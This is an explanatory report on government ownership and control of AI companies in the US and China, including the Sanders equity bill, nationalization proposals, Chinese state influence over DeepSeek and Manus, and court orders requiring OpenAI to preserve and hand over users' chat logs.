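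His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the computing equipment they use, or advanced robotics. The companies would pay in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and the tax would apply only to that part.

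The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares it pays to employees, though Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells $10 billion of new stock. The company is now worth $1.01 trillion, so the government's half is worth $5 billion more, though the government paid nothing. The new investors will insist on getting $10 billion of value for their $10 billion, so the government's gain comes from the existing private shareholders. They would have good reason to prefer that the company borrow instead, or build fewer data centres.

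A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose its members from lists that congressional leaders submit, the Senate would confirm them, and at most four could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would also place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. Sanders promised the government equal representation on the boards in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The commission's directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even when that cost shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it.

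Exactly half the votes is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority, and would usually be enough to pass one because many small shareholders don't vote. The bill would take half of every class of share, including the special shares that founders use to keep control. If SpaceX's separated AI business kept its parent's share classes, Musk's share of the votes would fall from 82% to 41%.

But the same rule would weaken Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation, which are meant to restrain the billionaires the bill targets. On a literal reading, the government would receive as many of Anthropic's Class T shares as the trust holds, and as many of OpenAI's Class N shares as the foundation holds, halving the voting power of both bodies. The trust could then no longer elect a majority of Anthropic's board without the government's agreement.

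The promised payments are also uncertain. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That is $350 billion a year, and the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. If the cash came from dividends, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the same dividend on the other half of the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are still raising money from investors, so they cannot pay out much.

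Sanders introduced the bill without a co-sponsor, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no later action by August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could veto a new version. Sanders has promised to revive a different AI bill in January, which would ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

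### Taking over companies that fail

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go further than the senator, but only if the companies collapse. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes splitting each company in two. Its research and products would go to something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. Its computers would become a regulated utility, perhaps with local or regional owners, as with water and electricity. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and investors would get no generous payout.

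This proposal is an essay that nobody has turned into a bill. The collapse it anticipates hasn't happened. Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock market in November. OpenAI found new investors at a higher valuation than in March, although it had cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion.

Waiting for the companies to fail would make a takeover much cheaper, because shareholders of a bankrupt company have little left to claim. But the essay predicts that they will fail because their models are expensive, soon out of date and hardly better than free ones. A public laboratory would inherit those problems. Its supporters can reply that a laboratory, like the space programme, needn't make a profit to be worth funding. Even so, if free models are nearly as good, the government could adapt one for much less money.

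| Proposal | What the government would own | Control it would gain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | About 5%, through a public fund | A share of the gains; no veto or board seats reported | No deal announced |
| Trump's June remarks | An unspecified stake for the public | None specified | Talks confirmed, no published terms |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half of every class of share | Half the votes, with board seats to match | In committee, about to lapse |
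| Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan | All of OpenAI and Anthropic, if they fail | Full command | An essay |

### Intel and US Steel

The Trump administration had already bought into other industries. By October 2026 it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy shares, and the legal authority for many of these deals was untested, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

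The largest deal was with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, money it had already promised Intel in grants and for a secure-chip programme. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion in 2026 before falling to about $41 billion. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no special right to information, and must vote with Intel's board except in a few cases. It can sell the shares and collect any dividends, but it can't use them to decide which chips Intel makes.

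The golden share in US Steel gives the US government no profits but much more say over the business. Trump obtained it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, send production abroad, cut promised investment, or close certain plants early. The government can also appoint a director. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto. The Chinese state holds small stakes with special rights in some of China's technology companies.

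A golden share in an AI company could require the president's consent before the company releases a powerful model, moves the model's weights abroad or changes its terms for the military. The president could use this veto to block a model's release, but not to direct how the model is developed. It would still give the government more control than anything in OpenAI's reported offer.

The US government can also influence a company without owning any of it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. The government owned no Nvidia shares at the time. Trump later said he had considered taking a stake and that it was "probably not too late".

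### A model the government wants released early

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model and its safety committee wants eight more weeks of testing. A Chinese company is about to release a competing model, and the White House wants OpenAI to release its model this week.

If the government's fund holds 5% of OpenAI in non-voting shares, it cannot influence the company as a shareholder. Officials can call Altman, offer him a contract, or threaten him with the Defense Production Act, but they could do all of that without owning shares. The stake would give them slightly more reason to do so. If an early release raised OpenAI's value by 4%, the fund would gain $2.5 billion, which is trivial in a federal budget of around $7 trillion.

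Senator Sanders's bill would give the fund a 50% voting stake. To get an immediate release, the White House would first have to persuade four of the seven commissioners, who could refuse because public safety is one of the goals the law would give them. If they agreed, the fund's directors could propose the release at the next board meeting, but they would hold half the seats and need one more vote.

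If the other directors kept refusing, the commission could try to replace them, but calling a shareholders' meeting would take up much of the eight weeks. The threat of a vote might work sooner, because directors who expect to lose their seats in a month may decide that the testing has gone on long enough. The safety committee could still halt the release under OpenAI's agreement with California, unless a court found that the new federal law overrode the agreement.

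The larger stake therefore gives the government real power over the release, but the commission holds that power, so the president's influence depends on whether he can control the commissioners. Courts may strike down the bill's limits on dismissing them, because the Supreme Court has struck down similar protection for the heads of two agencies since 2020. If the president could dismiss commissioners at will, he could get the release he wanted by replacing them, provided Congress gave him suitable names to choose from.

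### When the regulator owns shares

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. A government that profits from a model may hesitate to delay it, investigate it or let injured people sue its maker.

A defender of public stakes could answer that the government already has a large interest in these companies' profits. It taxes corporate profits at 21%, which is worth much more than 5% of the shares. Few people think the tax makes the government unfit to regulate business.

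Unlike the corporate tax, which applies to every company, a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favour it over its competitors. If the US government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in June 2026, the order against Fable 5 would have hurt a competitor of a company it partly owned. Anthropic's customers would have suspected the government's motive even if the danger had been real. OpenAI's suggestion that every large company give a similar stake would reduce this problem, but the government would still have a reason to protect the big companies from newcomers and free models, whose success would lower the value of its shares.

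Owning half of every company also creates an antitrust problem. US law generally forbids the same person from being a director of two competing firms, because the firms might stop competing. Senator Sanders's bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but American Action Forum points out that the commission's directors would all have the same goals. If they all voted to delay new models for safety reasons, it would be unclear whether they were following the law or breaking it.

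Payments to the public would also give voters a financial interest in AI. Under the bill, a 20% fall in the fund's average value would cut the yearly payment by 20%, or about $200 a person. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a president who did so would reduce every voter's payment, and the companies would say so in their advertisements.

Kalash proposes keeping the shares in a fund that has few or no votes and is separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would either have no board seats or fill them with independent people who have a purely financial mandate. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law. These rules would help, but the president would still choose who runs the regulators and might well appoint the fund's managers too. Trump also has a personal conflict of interest because he owns tens of millions of dollars'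 worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

A small, equal, non-voting stake in every large company would create a fairly mild conflict of interest, but it would also give the public very little money or control. If the aim is to share the profits of AI, a tax on all companies' profits would do it with less risk of favouritism. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) suggests taxing the energy that AI companies use and having the government develop its own AI.

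### Could the government seize a company?

A president probably can't nationalize an AI company by decree. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that soldiers needed the steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier.

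Congress could authorise the kind of government seizure that Truman attempted. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under an act of Congress, and a later act guaranteed the owners a return based on their earlier earnings. The government gave the railways back in 1920.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, which normally means the market price. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth nearly $2.5 trillion in November 2026, almost half of what the federal government collects in a year. If the government announced its plans in advance, the price might fall, but the owners would then argue in court about what the companies had been worth before the announcement.

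Senator Sanders's bill avoids compensation by calling the transfer a tax. IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) says the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the measure could face constitutional challenges. Opponents could cite a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the government must pay raisin growers when it requires them to hand over part of their crop. Supporters could answer that companies would issue new shares, so nobody would have to surrender old ones. A court may not accept that distinction, since the effect on a shareholder is nearly the same. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide direct taxes on property among the states by population. The bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity, which would help the government argue that this rule doesn't apply.

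#### What a seizure would deliver

Even a lawful takeover might not give the government a working AI company. It could copy the weights in a day and run the current model for as long as it had computers. Training the next model takes skilled staff, though, and the government can't make them stay. Most federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, while leading researchers earn millions. Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave over public pay, but count on others to stay for the mission. Some probably would, but many employees are foreign citizens, and some of those who joined Anthropic or OpenAI for the mission would refuse to work for this government or the next one.

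AI companies often use computers that belong to other companies. A government that seized Anthropic would have to keep paying Amazon, Google, SpaceX and its other suppliers, or also seize their data centres, some of which are abroad. Officials who want a particular company's model would therefore get it sooner by negotiating.

### The case for a single government project

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast some form of US government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He imagined officials persuading the leading companies to combine their work under government direction, much as the Pentagon directs defence contractors, rather than seizing the companies. The forecast could still come true, but in 2026 the government mostly made contract demands and issued orders to particular companies.

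He argues that AI much more capable than any human would decide military power, and that no country would leave such a weapon to a startup that Chinese spies could easily steal from. A government project could guard the model's weights as it guards nuclear secrets, with vetted staff in secure buildings. It would also have a chain of command and the money to build enormous data centres. A single project would remove the pressure on American companies to skip safety tests so they can release first, and the country could then use any lead over China to be careful.

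In March 2026, Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't know whether that would happen, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The remark went against his own interest, since such a project would absorb OpenAI, the company he heads. But he gave up nothing by making it, because nobody had asked him to hand the company over.

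R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the free-market case against all forms of nationalization, including small equity stakes. It argues that companies find out what works by competing, whereas officials would have to decide in advance which technical ideas deserve support. It recommends broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone instead. The objection is strong for everyday uses of AI, where thousands of firms can try things and most mistakes do little harm, but weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm from a mistake would be too great to learn by trial and error.

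Aschenbrenner's argument has a gap too, because secrecy conflicts with democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Truman learned of it only after he became president. Elected officials would nominally oversee a secret AI project, but a few people would control it in practice and might even use it to take power.

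### Bostrom's alternative: shareholders everywhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather let companies build AGI and spread their ownership around the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a listed American company whose shares anyone can buy, including foreign governments. A single country might own up to 20%. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and perhaps only citizens of countries that accept common AI safety rules could buy those. The US government would still regulate the company and could block a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalize the company. The company would also put data centres in several countries to make a seizure harder.

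Bostrom thinks letting investors from other countries own part of the leading AI company could work because it relies on existing property law, which powerful people want to keep. A Chinese or Saudi investor who owned part of the company would have less reason to race against it. He concedes that a United Nations project might be fairer, but says governments would take years to agree on one.

Bostrom also argues that his model would distribute ownership more equally than an American project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If a group owns everything in equal shares, the coefficient is 1 minus that group's share of the population. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so a project they all owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide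 stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92.

The comparison is clever but not very convincing. It treats ownership of AI companies as if it were as widely spread as stock ownership in general, but Musk alone controls SpaceX. It also doesn't separate financial returns from influence. A pension fund in Kenya might earn a return on Anthropic's Class A shares, but the founders would still have the majority of the general vote. To get what Bostrom describes, the companies would have to give up the share structures their founders have just built.

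The export order of June 2026 is a harder problem for Bostrom's proposal. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and owning Anthropic shares would not have restored their access. Bostrom leaves the host government free to block a model, but an order that discriminates by nationality defeats his purpose of giving other countries a reason to trust an American company. He proposes to remedy this with treaties and with data centres abroad that foreign governments could seize if Washington broke its commitments. A seized data centre would be useful for only a year or so without the company's engineers or its next model.

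Bostrom's model requires less than a single government project, and parts of it already exist. Foreigners can buy Anthropic's shares, and investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's last funding round. These foreign investors have a claim on the profits of American AI but almost no say in how the companies or the U.S. government will use it.

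## China: companies under party and state direction

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, is privately owned, and its founder controls the votes much as Elon Musk does at SpaceX. Even without owning shares, the Chinese government can still decide whether DeepSeek may offer a model to the Chinese public, whether foreigners may buy the company, and whether its founder may leave the country.

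### Who owns DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before it took outside money, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. In the first funding round, in June 2026, he invested about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) himself. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages and leave it there for five years.

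The exception was a state fund for the AI industry, which invested about $150 million directly. stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein* says it was the only outside investor with voting rights, though Reuters could not verify this. The fund had once planned to lead the round, so Liang may have partly succeeded in keeping the state's share small.

DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan. State-owned investors supplied 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state-owned investors' contribution bought them about 4.6% of the company.

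Company records name 31 new backers of DeepSeek, including China Mobile and China Telecom. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that they invested through a partnership that owns 17.265% of the company, and that they have no votes. A firm 99% owned by Liang kept 0.0001% of the partnership, presumably so that he can continue to manage it. The two telecoms companies might have more influence as suppliers than as investors, since DeepSeek needs computing power and both run large data centres.

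### Travel, chips and data

Most reports of the state directing DeepSeek come from unnamed people. In 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owned DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff and that the government had a say in who could invest. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* repeats both claims from that single report. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government imposed the travel limits.

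Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. Officials decided who needed approval based on people's importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times' version of the Bloomberg story. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, says that by September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives too. The reports are consistent, so some such system probably exists, but its size is unknown.

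Under a government regulation in force since 15 September 2026, ministries can impose an exit ban on a Chinese citizen who breaks export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security", as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The ministries must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

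Specialists disagree about how broadly this rule applies. Song and Guan's *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), written for a Chinese law firm, says that an exit ban requires an actual violation and that nobody may be kept in China merely because of their job or employer. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC, says the rule gives a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export rules.

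The wording supports Song and Guan's narrower reading. But they also cite an older law that lets ministries stop anyone from leaving if their departure "may endanger national security or interests". That law doesn't require a violation, so the narrower reading gives little protection to an engineer who has broken no rule.

There is stronger evidence that the Chinese government encourages companies to use domestic chips than that it bans foreign ones. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* reports that the government has urged companies to rely more on domestic suppliers such as Huawei. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei on programming tools for its AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports Donald Trump's claim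 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Trump is hardly a neutral source on Chinese policy. 智东西 says DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because Nvidia's advanced chips had become more expensive, which suggests that the company still wanted them.

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' personal data in China, where Chinese authorities can demand it. The government also seems to worry about data leaving the country. InternetUA relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

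### Manus and the sale to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human input. The Beijing company Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that July. On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the government's foreign-investment review office prohibited the purchase and ordered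 the parties to undo it. Meta had already completed the deal and built Manus's technology into some of its own products.

Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the legal basis was the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. The measures let officials review foreign purchases that affect national security and reverse those already completed. Meta was buying from a company in Singapore, but the measures also cover indirect investment in China. Beijing could therefore argue that Meta was acquiring a Chinese business through its foreign parent. That argument is weaker if Manus had closed its Chinese operations before the sale, as Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* says.

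The review office didn't say how it had dealt with this problem. Its published decision was a single sentence, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). *The Manus Decision* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

An order from Beijing is normally hard to enforce against an American buyer and a Singaporean seller. The exit bans probably helped, because they kept the people who ran Manus in China. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

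Tencent and other investors bought the shares back from Meta. Manus deleted data that some users had generated since the day Meta announced the deal, and it became independent again on 1 September. In October it announced new funding of more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to 联合早报's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the founders could travel again, and Xiao had been in Singapore in late September.

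Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore but is hiring in Beijing and developing products for the Chinese market. Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, told 联合早报 that a restructuring had tied the company more closely to Beijing. The higher valuation is consistent with this, since investors may think Manus is safer now that the government accepts its owners.

### Party committees and small state shares

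China's Company Law requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for Communist Party organisations to operate. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members. In state-owned companies, these organisations discuss and decide major questions. In private companies, the constitution gives them a weaker role, which includes guiding the company to obey the law and supervising its compliance.

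A party secretary at a private company has no formal power to choose its next model, but may still be influential if he is also a senior manager or knows the local officials who approve the company's permits. The legal scholars Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found in 2021 that private companies were much less likely than state-owned ones to write the party's role into their articles of association. Their finding suggests that many private owners resist or ignore pressure to give the party a formal position, though it doesn't measure informal influence.

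The state has also bought golden shares in internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao, and appointed one of its three directors. The other two can outvote him, but he sees the board's papers and can warn officials early. The reports on the state AI fund and DeepSeek mention voting rights but no board seat or veto.

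Milhaupt and fellow scholar Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that ownership is a poor guide to how close a Chinese company is to the state, because successful private companies also depend on official favour. DeepSeek fits their argument fairly well. Its state investors own about 5% of it and have few votes, but the government controls the permits it needs.

### Registration and content review

The 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, as well as content such as pornography and discrimination. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, a company cannot safely launch a chatbot until the regulator accepts its registration.

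A 2024 technical standard describes the review. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions on forbidden subjects. But it may refuse no more than 5% of a separate list of permitted questions, so a company can't pass by having its model avoid politics altogether.

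These rules give the state a say in how a model behaves as well as whether it is available, a power the American government mostly lacks. They cover services offered to the public in China but not research or internal use, so a company can train a model before officials review it.

Scholars disagree about how strict the system is. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China regulates AI fairly leniently outside political content because the government wants the industry to grow. The drafting of the 2023 rules supports her view. A draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were accurate, but after public comments the regulator asked them only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

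### The duty to assist intelligence work

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help. Read literally, these provisions could cover a request for DeepSeek's user records or for an engineer's help in altering a model.

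In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued on behalf of the telecoms company Huawei that the duty under Article 7 has limits. The law also requires agencies to respect people's rights, and the firm found nothing in it that authorised them to make a manufacturer install secret access to its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little if a company has no realistic way to refuse an agency that exceeds its powers. Jeremy Daum of Yale thinks foreigners pay too much attention to Article 7, because the security agencies would be powerful without it.

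Clarke's argument is more convincing, but it shows only that DeepSeek would probably have to comply with a demand. It is not evidence that an agency has made one, and because of the secrecy requirement, outsiders might never find out.

### What published weights put out of reach

A hospital in Brazil that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers sends no patient records to China, and the Chinese government can't switch off the hospital's copy. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on subjects censored in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and published the retrained model.

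But a copy of a model keeps whatever its maker trained into it until someone notices and removes it. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen is easy to find, but a slight slant in answers about trade policy could go unnoticed for years. Most people use DeepSeek through its app or website and don't have their own copy.

Liang has told investors that DeepSeek will continue to develop open-source technology, but the government could forbid it to publish its next model.

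### Comparison with the United States

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Independent courts | By law, foreign-investment security decisions are final, so Meta could not challenge the Manus order in court | Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures and won in one of two courts |
| Published orders | One sentence on Manus, and no public list of people who need approval to travel | Officials announced the measures against Anthropic publicly, and judges examined the paperwork |
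| Founders' freedom to leave | Two Manus founders could not leave for months | No known travel ban on the founder of a leading AI company |
| Refusing in public | No publicly known refusal by a leading AI company | Dario Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms |

The difference in the courts matters most because it affects the other three. In 2017 China's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. American judges also defer to the government on national security, and they can't review the substance of a president's decision to block a foreign purchase. But in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

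China and the United States differ less in whether they publish government orders. The US export order against Anthropic's models also came in a letter that explained little, and the public learned its wording from the press.

The US government can also restrict travel. In 1981 the Supreme Court let it revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Requiring an engineer's family to get approval for a holiday is a much broader restriction.

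Anthropic's public refusal hurt the company, but Amodei kept his job and later took it public. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in October 2020. Within days they stopped the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, and he stayed out of public view for about three months. AI founders in China would remember this when deciding whether to object publicly.

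### The government's case, and how independent the companies are

The Chinese government says its exit rules protect travellers' lawful rights as well as "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). On Manus, the commerce ministry said it supports companies that do business abroad as long as they follow Chinese law. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, defends the prohibition, arguing that it does not stop AI companies from expanding overseas. Manus has since launched a new version for foreign customers, which supports that argument.

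Beijing can also point out that Washington blocks foreign purchases and restricts exports of AI. If an American company had developed a promising AI product, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Tencent within six months, US officials would probably have tried to stop the sale. This comparison justifies reviewing the sale much better than it justifies keeping the founders in the country during the review.

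Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thinks the new exit rules give the government too much discretion. He told the news agency AFP that the security and criminal activities involved "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Travel limits may also backfire, because engineers who want international careers now have a reason to leave China early, before officials consider them important.

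The Cairo Review argues that Chinese AI companies have more freedom than many Americans assume, and calls the system "state steering". The government needs ambitious engineers and fast product development, and taking over the companies could drive engineers away and slow development. The article also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. The comparison is useful but uneven, because American contracts and court cases are much easier to examine than Chinese ones.

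DeepSeek's funding partly supports the article's view, since Liang took billions from state investors and gave them almost no votes. He can probably choose his researchers, technical methods and most of his products without asking anyone. But his voting control would not help him if the government told DeepSeek to stop publishing its weights, and he would have no independent court to turn to.

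## User conversations: who can obtain them

American AI companies can challenge government demands before independent judges, but judges can also order a company to keep its users' conversations and hand them over. In 2025 a judge issued such an order to OpenAI in a copyright case that did not involve most of the people whose chats the order covered.

### The chats users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted the chatbot's records to see how often it reproduced their work. They also suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence.

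OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the company save everything. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered it to keep all output data "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. She did so partly because OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would save any of this data without an order.

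The chat preservation order applied to free and paid personal accounts, small-team accounts, and most businesses that use OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stores their messages. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, as MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025) reports. A few users tried to intervene, but the court refused because they weren't parties to the case, according to an Ars Technica article that aggregoctt reposted.

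OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides in the case. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI stop keeping the data it had saved from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved from everyone else, so a chat that an American deleted in June 2025 may still exist. It also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, mostly news sites.

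OpenAI's promise had always included an exception for legal requirements, though few users had probably noticed it. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but a private litigant only has to persuade a judge that the evidence is relevant and worth the burden of producing it. Users had to rely on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, and OpenAI had its own reason to keep evidence from the publishers.

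### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that they got a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business customers. The sample predates the order on deleted chats, so most of it is probably chats that users had not deleted.

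OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied after using a process meant to remove or mask personal details, and it restricted what the publishers' lawyers could copy or print. These protections are useful, but someone who mentions their town, job and illness may be recognisable without a name.

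Each handover can make the next one harder to refuse. OpenAI complained that Wang had relied on Anthropic's agreement to produce five million conversations in another case. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked her to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, which the company denies (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). The latest publicly known step in the dispute over the logs came in August, when OpenAI opposed sanctions that could stop it from using the 20 million chats in its defence (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

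In other civil cases, such as a divorce, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data, where legally possible and appropriate. A notified user can ask a judge to block or narrow the demand.

### How the state obtains a conversation

Police and federal agents mostly use the Stored Communications Act to obtain user conversations. This 1986 law covers records that communications and storage companies hold. Intelligence agencies have separate powers.

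| Route | Who approves it | What it yields | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, usually without a judge | Name, contact and payment details, login records | Often, if the company tells them |
| Search warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause | Conversations and uploaded files | Often, unless a judge orders secrecy |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Name, address, length of service and billing records | Rarely |
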